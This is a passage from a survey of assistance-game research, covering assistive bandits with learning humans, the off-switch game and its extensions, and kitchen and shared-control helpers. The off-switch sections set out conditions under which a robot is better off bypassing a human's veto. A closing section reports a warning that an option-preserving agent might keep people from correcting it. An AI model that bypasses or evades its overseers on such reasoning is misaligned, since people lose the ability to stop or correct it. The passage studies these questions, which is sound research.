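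This advantage shrinks in the pre-emptive mode, where the robot sees which arm she would choose only by letting her pull it. Suppose the robot has just pulled the 0.8 arm and hands control back to learn whether it paid. One time in five it didn't, and she moves to one of the other three arms, which pay 0.4 on average. Checking the best arm's result this way therefore lowers the expected payout of the next round by 0.08. Her choice also reflects only the latest payout, so if the robot explores for ten rounds before handing back, it learns nothing about the first nine payouts. An ε-greedy person's choice is a less exact signal, but it draws on everything she has seen, so the robot can explore for many rounds and then learn the results by watching her for a few.

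### How much her choices must tell

Proposition 6 gives a minimum for the information that any successful assistant needs. Suppose there are N arms, each equally likely to be the best, and the robot picks a wrong one in round t with probability at most f. Then

I ≥ (1 − f) log₂ N − 1

where I is the mutual information, in bits, between the identity of the best arm and all her choices up to that round. With four arms and an error rate of 5%, it comes to 0.95 × 2 − 1 = 0.9 bits.

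The reasoning, known as Fano's inequality, starts with log₂ N bits of uncertainty about which arm is best. A robot that is nearly always right has little of this uncertainty left. It has at most 1 bit about whether its pick is right, plus at most log₂ N bits about which arm is best in the fraction f of cases where its pick is wrong. Her choices must have removed the rest.

The allowance of 1 bit is generous, because a yes-or-no outcome that goes one way 95% of the time carries only 0.29 bits. Using that figure instead raises the requirement for four arms to about 1.61 bits. With two arms, the simple version gives a negative number and so requires nothing. Both versions give only a necessary condition, since a robot could receive enough bits and still use them badly.

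A corollary sets the same minimum for the information her choices carry about the payouts she has seen. If she ignores her own experience, a robot that learns about the payouts only from her choices can't give her useful help. Meeting the minimum also depends on the robot, because if an arm has hardly ever been pulled, she has had little chance to learn whether it is the best, and her choices can't reveal much about it.

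To test the idea, Chan and colleagues measured how much the first five choices of about a dozen simulated people revealed about the best arm, and compared this with the regret of each person and robot together. The correlation was −0.82, so regret tended to be lower when the choices revealed more. Versions of the same strategy with less randomness were easier to assist. In *Human irrationality*, noise could help the robot because how often a person erred depended on how much she cared. But an ε-greedy person's random picks don't depend on how good the arms are, so they only make her choices less informative.

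### What help gained and lost in simulation

The main experiments used four arms and 50 rounds under interception. Each arm gave a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise gave 0. Chan and colleagues averaged results over 100,000 simulated games. The best arm gives an average reward of 0.8 per round, so someone who knew it from the start would collect about 40, and someone who picked at random would collect about 25.

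The simulations included five kinds of learner. Besides the ε-greedy and win-stay-lose-shift players, one used Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best given the payouts so far. Another, the "upper credible limit" player, favours arms she is unsure about and adds some noise; researchers have used this strategy to model how people play bandits. The last followed the Gittins index, the optimal strategy for an endless bandit with discounted rewards. A sixth simulated person already knew how well each arm paid and chose at random one time in ten.

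They trained a separate robot for each of the six people. The training algorithm could use the simulated payouts to improve the robot's policy, but the policy itself received only the robot's last pull and the human's latest request. They then paired every robot with every person. The table gives the change in total reward compared with the person playing alone.

| Person | Robot trained for her | Robot trained for an ε-greedy learner | Robot trained for someone who knows |
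|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |
| Already knows the arms | +1.46 | +0.24 | +1.46 |

With the right robot, the win-stay-lose-shift player had a regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted player. Proposition 5 implies that this player and the robot could have matched the optimal strategy exactly, and Chan and colleagues attribute the gap to imperfect training. Imperfect training also explains the Gittins player's losses, since a robot that carried out all her requests would have had zero losses.

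The ε-greedy player's reward rose by 2.13 with a robot trained for ε-greedy learners and fell by 3.95 with one trained for a player who already knows her preferences, a difference of about 6 out of a possible 40. Training the robot for a player who is still learning isn't enough if it is the wrong kind of learner, since a robot trained for Thompson sampling lowered her reward by 2.18. The robot trained for ε-greedy learners worked better across different kinds of learner, and it helped all four of the imperfect ones at least a little. A designer who doesn't know how the user learns might start with that robot, though the evidence for this is one column of a table.

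A separate test measured how much probability the robot's belief placed near the true payouts after it had watched five choices, on a logarithmic scale where the prior scores 0. When the human was an ε-greedy learner, the robot scored 0.49 with the right model of her and −0.23 with the model that assumed she already knew the payouts. With the wrong model, watching her left the robot's belief less accurate than its prior.

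In the turn-taking and pre-emptive modes, a robot with the right model of the player still lowered regret for the ε-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and upper-credible-limit players. A robot that assumed a learner already knew the arms' rewards again led to more regret than no help in almost every case.

### When a learner is worth watching

The robot in the pre-emptive game starts watching only after the person has had some experience. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar order through mathematical design instead of training. In its model, a recommender system suggests one item at a time, and the user accepts it unless another is clearly better. She learns from the items she accepts, while the system observes only whether she accepted.

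Their method first keeps recommending items until she has accepted a set number of recommendations. Then it offers the items in turn and drops each one as soon as she rejects it, until one is left. Dropping items too soon might lose her true favourite because of a few unlucky early experiences. For a user with the standard level of caution, K items and a tolerated failure rate of δ, the first phase needs 2K ÷ δ acceptances. With four items, that is 160 for a 5% failure rate and 800 for 1%. Yao and colleagues prove that no method that sees only her decisions can avoid this kind of growth. A system that could see her rewards would need only about one and a half times as much data to go from 5% to 1%, because its requirement grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

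Waiting is right if the robot needs to know only her favourite, but less suitable if it also needs to know how far behind the other options are, for example because the favourite might run out. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) proves that an observer's error about a worse arm can't in general shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times she tries it. Halving the unavoidable error therefore takes four times as many tries. A person who learns efficiently soon stops trying bad arms, so an observer can find out less about them the better she plays.

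A person's exploration helps an observer only if it responds to the payouts she sees. Guo and colleagues give the example of someone who pulls arms at random for a fixed period and then commits to the one with the best average. The observer learns nothing from her random pulls, because they don't depend on the payouts, and learns from her final choice only which arm had the best average.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the learner currently believes about the arms, whether or not she is right. They find that this works only while she still divides her choices among the arms. The Boltzmann formula from the drinks example shows why. With two arms and β = 1, a person who picks the lower-rated arm 40% of the time rates it 0.41 below the other, and one who picks it 30% of the time rates it 0.85 below. Watching enough choices will tell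 these two people apart. A person who picks it 1% of the time rates it 4.6 below, and one who picks it 0.1% of the time rates it 6.9 below, but in fifty choices either person would most likely never pick it.

Even in the favourable period, the method requires many observations. In one set of simulations, Petriconi and colleagues had the learner keep her choice probabilities fixed for 500 to 2,000 rounds at a time so that the observer could estimate them from how often she made each choice. A household robot that left that many decisions to its owner would save them very little effort.

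Finding the favourite is far easier. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, which describes the assistive bandit as the closest earlier work, proves that an observer can do it with a very simple rule. If the observer always picks the learner's previous choice, its regret is at most 1 more than hers. This rule can't do better than the learner, however. To do that, the robot has to influence what she tries, as the exploring robot does.

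### Simulated people and real shoppers

Chan and colleagues used short computer programs in place of humans in all their experiments. They list this as a major limitation, along with the lack of any environment whose state changes with the players' actions. Chan has since criticised the paper further. He suspects that the setting is too simple to be interesting, and he regards the result about copying a learner as the paper's main contribution. The finding about win-stay-lose-shift, which the paper calls surprising, now seems obvious to him. He also thinks that training a network against a known program avoids the hard part, which is building a model of human learning into a real system, and that even a toy application with real human data would have made the paper much stronger.

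The human model was also a problem in a direct extension of the game. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a person who avoids risk more than is good for her and a robot that corrects for it. In these tests, the robot knew the exact form and strength of her bias. It saw what kind of reward she received but not how much she valued it. On a bandit where the risky arm was better, the robot's help raised her average total from 81.98 to 84.12, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. On one where the safe arm was better, it lowered her total from 161.41 to 159.18, because her bias had already led her to the better arm.

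A study with real people offers some evidence that they need experience before they can state a preference. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as the neckline and the material. Participants could answer immediately or first ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study shows that experience lets people answer, but it didn't check whether they would have been happy with the sweaters they described.

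Saracay and colleagues then built simulated shoppers on this pattern and tested five language models as shopping assistants. After up to five turns of conversation, each model recommended five items and the shopper picked one. A shopper could recognise the right item only by features that the conversation had helped her form a view on. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the full list of preferences at the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time. Shoppers who had yet to form their preferences chose the right item 27.6% of the time, and none of the five models exceeded 56% in any product category. The models could search well enough, but they did too little to help shoppers work out what they wanted. GPT-5.2, for example, asked a median of nine clarifying questions, many of which a shopper could not have answered before seeing some examples.

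## Leaving the human only a veto: the off-switch game

In the games so far, the human did some of the work herself, by making staples, pulling an arm or preparing a drink, and the robot learned from watching her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a case in which the robot does all the work and the human can only let it go ahead or stop it.

The robot has a plan that is worth U to her. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

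- It can act at once, bypassing her, for a reward of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a reward of 0.
- It can tell her the plan and wait. She then either allows the plan, for a reward of U, or switches the robot off, for a reward of 0.

"The Off-Switch Game" examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch working. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable the switch because, as co-author Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In an assistance game, the robot's reason to leave the switch working depends on how much the human's veto is worth.

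### What the veto is worth

A robot that decides alone acts if the average of U is positive and switches itself off otherwise. It expects max(E[U], 0), where E stands for the average over its belief. If it waits and she always decides correctly, only good plans go ahead, and it expects E[max(U, 0)]. The value of leaving her the veto is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose U is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Acting yields 10 on average. If the robot waits, the human allows the plan when it is good, which happens 60% of the time and yields 30 on average. Otherwise she stops it, which yields 0. Waiting therefore yields 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so the veto is worth 8.

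Those 8 units are harm that she prevents, since 40% of plans are bad and would lose 20 on average. If the range were −60 to 40, the robot alone would switch itself off. The veto would still be worth 8, but the gain would come from good plans that the robot would have abandoned. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that if she is rational, the veto is never worth less than zero, and it is worth something whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

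If U is uniform from 5 to 15, acting still yields 10, but the veto is worth nothing because she would never use it. (This is the root of the objection that deference ends once the robot has learned enough.)

The formula gives the value of information, as in the drinks example. Here the robot observes her decision, which shows whether U is above or below zero. Letting her choose reduced the reward by 0.4 in the drinks example, but here it doesn't reduce the reward at all. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the original results depend on this assumption. If checking the plan reduced her reward by 1, the veto would still be worth 7 in the first example, but in the second the robot should act without asking.

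### When she makes mistakes

The veto is useful only because her decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would yield 5 in either example, which is worse than acting.

A person who makes mistakes is somewhere between these cases. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever U is. With U uniform from −40 to 60, waiting yields

18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e

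because she now stops some good plans and allows some bad ones. This is better than acting only if e is below 8/26, or about 0.31. With U uniform from 5 to 15, waiting yields 10 − 10e, so even a small chance of a mistake is a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the same for a robot that is certain of U: waiting is then optimal only if she is perfectly rational. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

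A noisily rational human's mistakes reduce the value of waiting less than mistakes at a fixed rate would, because she makes most of them when little is at stake. With β = 0.1 in the Boltzmann formula, she decides correctly 73% of the time if the plan is worth 10 or −10, and 98% of the time if it is worth 40 or −40. (The paper's β is the reciprocal of this one, so a larger β in the paper means more mistakes.) With U uniform from −40 to 60, she is wrong about 14% of the time, which reduces the value of waiting by 1.5. Mistakes at the same rate but unrelated to the stakes would reduce it by 3.6.

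For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Theorem 2 gives the advantage of waiting over the best alternative:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows a plan worth U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because her decisions aren't random, and it depends on both the robot's uncertainty and how closely those decisions follow U.

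The table applies the theorem to a plan with an average worth of 10.

| Robot's standard deviation | She is always right | She is noisily rational (β = 0.1) | She decides by coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +7.6 | +6.0 | −5.0 |
| 5 | +0.04 | −2.3 | −5.0 |

The same noisy person is worth waiting for when the robot is very unsure and worth bypassing when it is fairly sure.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, remove the assumptions of a normal distribution and Boltzmann errors. She has only two options, so any mistake means picking the worse one. They therefore treat an erring human as a rational player who sometimes has exactly the opposite preferences, which turns the problem into a standard Bayesian game, one in which players are unsure of each other's type. The value of waiting becomes

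P(good) · P(she is right | good) · E[U | good] + P(bad) · P(she is wrong | bad) · E[U | bad]

The theorem as printed has the wrong probability in the last term, but the proof has the right one. The robot needs only five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, its average worth if good and if bad, and the human's reliability in each case. The shape of the robot's belief doesn't otherwise matter.

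For U uniform from −40 to 60 and a single error rate e, this gives 18 − 26e again. But her two error rates may differ. If she never stops a good plan but allows bad ones with probability e, waiting yields 18 − 8e. That is never below 10, the value of acting alone, because at worst she approves every plan. If she never allows a bad plan but stops good ones with probability e, waiting yields 18 − 18e, which is better than acting alone only if e is below 0.44. So when a plan looks good on average, the robot can have a reason to bypass a supervisor who stops good plans, but not one who only errs by allowing bad ones. The 2016 conclusion stands, but it depends on which mistakes she makes as well as how many.

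### One bit about one plan

The human can only allow or veto the plan, so her choice carries at most 1 bit of information. With U uniform from −40 to 60, it carries 0.97 bits. If she allows the plan, the robot learns that U is between 0 and 60, but it can't tell whether the plan is worth 1 or 59.

An ordinary choice, such as tea over coffee, also reveals something about the option she passed over, whereas a veto compares the plan only with doing nothing. Suppose the robot has two plans, each worth between −40 and 60 independently of the other, and proposes one of them. If she allows it, there is still a 30% chance that the other plan was better, and her answer gives no hint of this. The pair expect 18. If she could choose between both plans and doing nothing, they would expect 28.8. Letting the robot propose the second plan after a veto brings the figure to 25.2, but a mediocre first plan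 would still go through. (Her answer would reveal more about the second plan if the two were alike.)

A robot with many possible plans therefore has to choose well before the human gets any say. This limits the value of making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, as a safety measure, so that it always waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a noisy estimate of what a customer wanted. The average reward was highest when the robot gave that estimate its proper weight. Adding more uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but lowered the reward, and the loss was larger when the robot had more plans to choose from.

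### Letting her express preferences first

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, give the human a way to tell the robot more. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it, who then acts. Here the human's message is a list of comparisons, such as which of two risottos she prefers when they differ only in the amount of butter. In the example, she prefers 6.5 units to 3.5 and 7 to 5, among other comparisons. The robot uses these to estimate how much she would like any amount. It can then make a new recipe, stick with the best one she knows, or propose the new recipe and let her decide.

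Both her comparisons and her final decision may contain random errors. Benavoli and colleagues find the same pattern as in 2016:

- If she makes no errors, leaving the decision to her is never worse than the alternatives.
- If she makes errors and the robot is certain what she wants, leaving it to her is never best.
- If she makes errors and the robot is uncertain, the answer depends on the size of each.

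In the 2016 game, the robot's uncertainty was an assumption, whereas here it is whatever remains after the robot has learned from the human's comparisons. A learning method that keeps only a single best estimate discards this uncertainty. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot using such a method never left the decision to her. Three robots that tracked their uncertainty, with varying precision, sometimes did, and they differed little from one another. The first robot's behaviour follows from its design, since it allows for her errors but assigns no probability to being wrong itself. A designer could still build such a robot unintentionally, because many standard learning methods output only a best estimate.

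Benavoli and colleagues also consider messages that reduce the human's reward. In this case, a robot that is certain what she wants never asks, even if she is perfectly rational. An uncertain robot asks only if it expects her answer to increase her reward by more than the message reduces it.

### Options she cannot rank

She may find two recipes too similar to tell which she likes better. When Benavoli and colleagues let her say so instead of guessing, the conclusion becomes a little more favourable to her. A robot that is certain of her tastes loses nothing by leaving the decision to her if she can tell the options apart, but it should still decide for itself if she can't, partly because the model penalises an undecided answer.

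The problem is different if she judges by two standards that conflict. Suppose a richer risotto is worth 30 more to her for taste and 20 less for health. To answer yes or no, she must weigh taste against health, and the weights may vary from day to day. Let the weight on taste average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She accepts the richer recipe whenever that weight is above 0.4, which is about 84% of the time.

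In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a fully rational person who answers this way looks error-prone to the robot. If the robot is certain that the richer recipe is worth 5 on balance, it treats her refusals as mistakes and stops asking. For the same reason, they object to the usual way of collecting preference data for training chatbots, which generally makes people pick one of two answers.

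The remedy is to let her answer that she can't compare the two. Leaving the decision to a rational human is then never dominated, meaning that no other action is better by her standards. This restores the 2016 result in a weaker form, because when her standards conflict, the robot has no reason to bypass her but may have no reason to prefer waiting either.

### When the robot knows something she doesn't

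The original game assumes that the human knows exactly what the plan is worth. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files from a woman's computer. She knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code suits 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code gives a payoff of 0.

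| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average reward is 1. The best policy is to run old-style code without asking and wait only with new-style code, which yields 1.75. The gain comes from old-style code on version 1.0, which works but which she would have stopped for fear that it was new-style code, which crashes the computer.

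So an assistant can be right to bypass a perfectly rational human. Garber and colleagues prove that if one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, the pair lose nothing by letting that player decide. In the 2016 game, the human is that player. If the assistant here could tell her which code it had, she would also know everything relevant that it knows, and it could always wait for her decision.

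Running old-style code unasked teaches the assistant nothing about her computer. If they played repeatedly on the same computer, with fresh code each time, the assistant would learn the version the first time it had new-style code and waited. On average, it would lose at most 0.5 in total from this delay, compared with knowing the version from the start. It would lose an average of 1 if it instead waited in the first round regardless of the code.

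*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. The grab is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf bracket is sound and −840 if it is failing. The robot's sensors show which is true, but the operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of failure at 30%. By her estimate, the grab is worth 49 on average, so she would allow it. The robot can only act or ask, and asking carries a penalty of 100.

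Suppose the bracket is failing. If the operator doesn't take the robot's question as a warning, she will approve the grab, so the robot has no reason to ask and the load falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is failing, she will stop the grab. Asking is then worthwhile if the robot thinks there is more than about a 12% chance (100 ÷ 840) that she would object to the damage.

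The robot doesn't know how much the human cares about safety compared with speed. In Tong's repeated version of the off-switch game, it learns this mainly from her overrides after it asks. When it acts without asking, it doesn't find out whether she would have stopped it.

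## Doing the parts that every goal shares: kitchen helpers and shared control

Tong's warehouse robot can only grab the load or ask. But many tasks have several steps, and a robot can do some steps and leave the rest to the human. In the drinks example, tea and coffee both need boiling water. If the robot boils the water and leaves her to pick a tin, her choice still reveals her taste, and she does less work.

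Suppose boiling the water accounts for 0.3 of the 0.4 that her effort subtracts. If the robot boils the water and she chooses the tin, her effort subtracts only 0.1. The first morning is then worth 0.9, compared with 0.7 if the robot makes tea without consulting her, so leaving her the choice is better even if there is only one morning. For a robot that is already 95% sure she prefers tea, the break-even point falls from eight mornings to two.

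### A pie with an unknown filling

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) use a kitchen example to show how such plans arise. A robot has to bake a pie for a human but doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. She is busy and can't answer questions until later. All three pies need the same dough, so the robot makes it first, waits until she is available to ask which filling she wants, and then finishes the pie.

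Suppose the dough takes three steps, filling and baking together take one more, and she becomes available after the third step. The right pie is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, each step before the pie is ready subtracts 0.05, and the robot considers the three fillings equally likely.

| Plan | Pie ready after | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a filling and finish the pie | 4 steps | 0.13 |
| Wait for her, ask, then make the whole pie | 7 steps | 0.65 |
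| Make the dough, ask, then add the filling | 4 steps | 0.80 |

A system that first learns a reward function and then acts on it can follow the first two plans but not the third. It doesn't cook while it is still learning. Once it starts cooking, it plans as if it will get no more feedback, so it does what is best on average, like the robot in the paperclip and staple game. A finished pie of any kind is worth a third on average and plain dough is worth nothing, so the system has no reason to stop after making the dough.

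Shah and colleagues prove that learning first and acting afterwards is a special case of assistance in which the human only communicates, and finishes before the robot acts. Without these restrictions, the robot can also choose plans that depend on future feedback, such as "make the dough, then use whichever filling she names".

The order also affects which questions the robot asks. In another kitchen example, the human wants an apple pie, but the apples may have worms, and the robot doesn't know how she wants it to dispose of bad ones. A system that has to finish learning before it cooks must ask at the outset or not at all. The assistive robot picks the apples first and asks only if it finds worms. If a question subtracts 0.1 from the reward and one batch in five has worms, waiting reduces the average penalty for asking from 0.1 to 0.02.

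### How a human and a robot divide a recipe

In the cooking game of Malik and colleagues, the human can't tell the robot which dish she wants. The robot begins with the meat, which the sandwich and the soup both need. Meanwhile, the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. If she were cooking alone, doing nothing would waste a step. Here it rules out soup, because she would have started on the tomatoes if she wanted soup. Preparing bread or meat instead could leave the robot unsure.

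With only these two recipes, the pair could manage without a signal. Both dishes contain one unit of meat and one of bread, so the robot can prepare those whichever dish they are making, while the human adds either two units of tomato or one more of bread. If she knows the robot's plan, they finish in two steps, and the robot never needs to know the recipe.

The robot needs signals from the human when the recipes have less in common. Suppose the human might also want a stew with three units of meat and one of tomato, and any extra ingredient spoils a dish. The robot can still start with meat. But to finish in two steps, it must then add bread or nothing for a sandwich, and meat or tomato for a stew, so it has to learn something from her first move. If she wants stew, she should begin with meat, because tomatoes would suggest soup.

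Malik and colleagues compared the optimal pair with a baseline in which the human cooks as if she were alone, picking at random among the ingredients her dish needs. In the baseline, the robot is often still unsure after one step. With three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always made the right dish, while the baseline pair failed up to half the time.

In a further test with four recipes, pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time if the human chose actions that would teach the robot, even when she made Boltzmann errors. If she didn't teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time when she was otherwise rational and about 40% when she made these errors. The humans in these tests were simulated. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with real people, which they call very preliminary, and found some signs that people teach a robot they are cooking with.

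Solving even this small kitchen was difficult before their modified Bellman update. The usual method, value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards, calculating the value of every robot plan from the values one step later. Each plan is conditional: for example, prepare meat now, then bread if she prepares bread, tomatoes if she prepares tomatoes, and nothing if she prepares meat. The older method also searched over every rule the human might follow, which isn't necessary because she knows the recipe. Once the robot's plan is fixed, the values for the next step already show which action is best for her. The update becomes

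V(s, σ) = R(s) + γ · max over aᴴ of Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · V(s′, σ(aᴴ))

Here the state s includes the recipe she wants, σ is the robot's plan, aᴿ is its first action, and σ(aᴴ) is how the plan continues after she does aᴴ. The sum runs over the possible next states. With two ingredients and three recipes, the older method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory and the new one took 0.16 seconds. The version for people who make mistakes replaces the maximum with an average over a noisy human's choices.

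### Moving toward several goals at once

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, applied the same idea to robot arms. A person steers the arm with a joystick and the robot adds movements of its own. This is called shared-control teleoperation. Most earlier systems predicted a single goal and helped only once they were confident about it. Javdani and colleagues' robot starts helping immediately, by choosing the movement a that minimises

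Σ b(g) · Q(x, u, a; g)

where b(g) is the probability of goal g, x is the position of the arm, and u is the person's joystick input. Q is a cost here, so lower is better. It measures how much work would remain for goal g after this movement. The robot updates b(g) by Bayes' rule, using a model of a noisily rational person. It counts only her joystick inputs as evidence. If it also counted the arm's motion, its own movement toward a goal would make it more confident in that goal.

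This approximation, called hindsight optimization, calculates the remaining cost as if the robot would know the goal from the next step onwards. The robot in the apprenticeship game assumed the opposite, that it would never learn anything more. In the pie kitchen, a robot using hindsight optimization would make the dough and then rightly wait. But it would never give up reward to ask about the filling, because it would always expect to know the answer by the next step. Javdani and colleagues consider the method suitable for shared control because the person keeps providing information through the joystick.

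How much the robot can help before it knows the goal depends on where the goals are. Suppose two goals are equally likely, one 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the other 30 degrees to the right. If the arm moves straight ahead, it initially approaches both at 87% of its speed. Once it is directly between them, moving toward one means moving away from the other, so the robot stops helping until the person steers to one side.

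At that point, a push to the left or right clearly distinguishes the two goals. The robot has done the part of the movement that both goals share and left her the informative part, although the method doesn't plan for this. Javdani and colleagues chose not to have the robot move the arm just to learn more from her next input, partly because earlier research suggested that people get frustrated when a system treats them as a source of answers.

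### What users gained and what they disliked

In the main user study, people used a robot arm to pick up one of three bites of food with a fork. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, and users pressed a button to switch modes. The analysis covered 22 able-bodied people, who generally made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, a predict-then-act system, hindsight optimization, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite.

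The predict-then-act system took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to help, and it helped for only 31% of the time. By then, users had already done the most tedious part, turning the fork to point downward, which was the same for every bite. The hindsight system turned the fork at the start. Users succeeded more often, finished faster and moved the joystick less with it than with either direct control or the predict-then-act system, and eight of the 22 users never needed to switch modes.

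The more a method did for users, the less in control they felt, and this held for every pair of methods. Even so, they liked the hindsight system more than the predict-then-act system and ranked it higher. Full autonomy was the fastest method, but people on average ranked it below direct control. That difference wasn't statistically significant. One user complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

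The results were different for an easier task, in which ten people with experience in robotics used the arm to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. The hindsight system was again faster and needed less joystick input, but participants felt more in control with the predict-then-act system. They also tended to prefer it. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale where 1 meant predict-then-act, 4 meant no preference and 7 meant hindsight, though with so few people this preference wasn't statistically significant. One participant said of the hindsight system, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". People may be less willing to give up control of the shared steps when they can easily do them themselves.

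In the recordings, one person who preferred the hindsight system let it do most of the moving and used the joystick only to correct its course. This person never steered along one axis, because the robot was already moving toward all three objects in that direction. Input along that axis would have given the robot little information about which object the person wanted. Another person, who preferred the predict-then-act system, sometimes pushed against the hindsight system's help and would have done so even if the system had identified the right object. This was apparently because the robot was trying to reach the object in a way the person didn't want.

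A robot can also help by doing a different part of the job. In a third study, a person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them. Every box needed a stamp, so the robot could work on any box the person was unlikely to be using. The robot using hindsight optimization changed course as the person moved, while the predict-then-act version chose a box and ignored the person's later movements. With hindsight optimization, people spent less time waiting and less time with a hand dangerously close to the robot's. The results for total time were mixed, partly because the predict-then-act robot could use a better motion planner once it had chosen a box. Laidlaw and colleagues, who trained an assistant for building in Minecraft, also argue that an assistant should complement what its user does instead of just predicting or replacing it.

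### Keeping options open until the objective is known

Making dough is useful for every pie, but adding blueberries is useful for only one and rules out the other two. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) analyse decisions that can rule out some goals, using what they call a delayed specification assistance game. The robot acts without learning anything about the objective until a random time, when the human reveals it completely. The paper compares the robot to an empty restaurant, which should prepare for a range of orders before any customer arrives.

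From time t onwards, the robot simply does what is best for the true objective. Before then, Turner and colleagues prove, it should maximise the expected value of

Σ γⁱ · R̄(sᵢ) + γᵗ · V̄(sₜ)

The sum runs over the steps before t. R̄(s) is the reward for being in state s, averaged over the possible objectives. V̄(s) is the best total reward the robot could achieve from s if it knew the objective, averaged in the same way. The first part rewards acting on its current best guess, and the second rewards being in a good position when the answer comes. (The second part measures the robot's own options; a related measure, empowerment, can be applied to the human's.)

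If the human has the same probability p of revealing the objective at every step, the robot can treat the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process, which is much easier to solve than a POMDP. The reward for each state is then (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s), and the discount factor is (1 − p)γ. The sooner the robot expects an answer, the more it should favor states from which it can still pursue any of the possible objectives, rather than act on its best guess.

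In the pie example, whether the robot should wait or guess a filling depends on how likely the human is to return. Suppose the dough is ready, filling it takes no time, and a discount factor of 0.9 replaces the 0.05 penalty per step. Adding a filling now is worth a third on average. If the human has probability p of returning at each step, leaving the dough plain is worth 0.9p ÷ (0.1 + 0.9p), which is 0.47 if p is 10% and 0.31 if p is 5%. The robot should wait if p is above about 5.6% and guess otherwise.

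Turner and colleagues use this to explain why a robot should avoid side effects. A robot whose only stated goal is to cross a room may break furniture on the way. The damage doesn't affect that goal, but it could make the robot much less able to do what people turn out to want. A robot that expects a fuller objective later therefore has a reason to be careful now.

Turner and colleagues tested this idea on an existing method, attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for actions that change its ability to achieve a set of randomly generated goals, compared with doing nothing. In one small grid world, the agent could reach its goal by pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. In another, it could bump into a person walking back and forth. Each agent acted for ten steps before learning its true objective, and they scored it on 1,000 random objectives.

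In the crate world, the cautious agent scored higher than an ordinary one on 78% of the objectives. In the world with the person, it did so on only 49%, and the median difference was almost zero. Turner and colleagues don't know why the results differed. One possible reason is that bumping into someone doesn't close off many options in such a simple world, whereas getting a crate stuck in a corner does. If so, keeping options open would not be enough to prevent harms that leave the robot as capable as before.

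The model also leaves out a problem from the drinks example, that the robot could lose information by acting. In the model, the human reveals the objective at a time that doesn't depend on what the robot does, so the robot can spoil an option but can't prevent her from saying what she wanted. Turner and colleagues warn that in a shared environment, an agent trying to preserve its own options might prevent people from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach it.

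### When there is little to share

Shared steps help only as much as the goals overlap. The sandwich and the soup have two units in common, but if stew is also possible, the three dishes share only the meat. If the human might also want a fruit salad, no ingredient suits every dish. The robot could still prepare meat because most of the likely dishes need it, but it would risk preparing something the human doesn't need.

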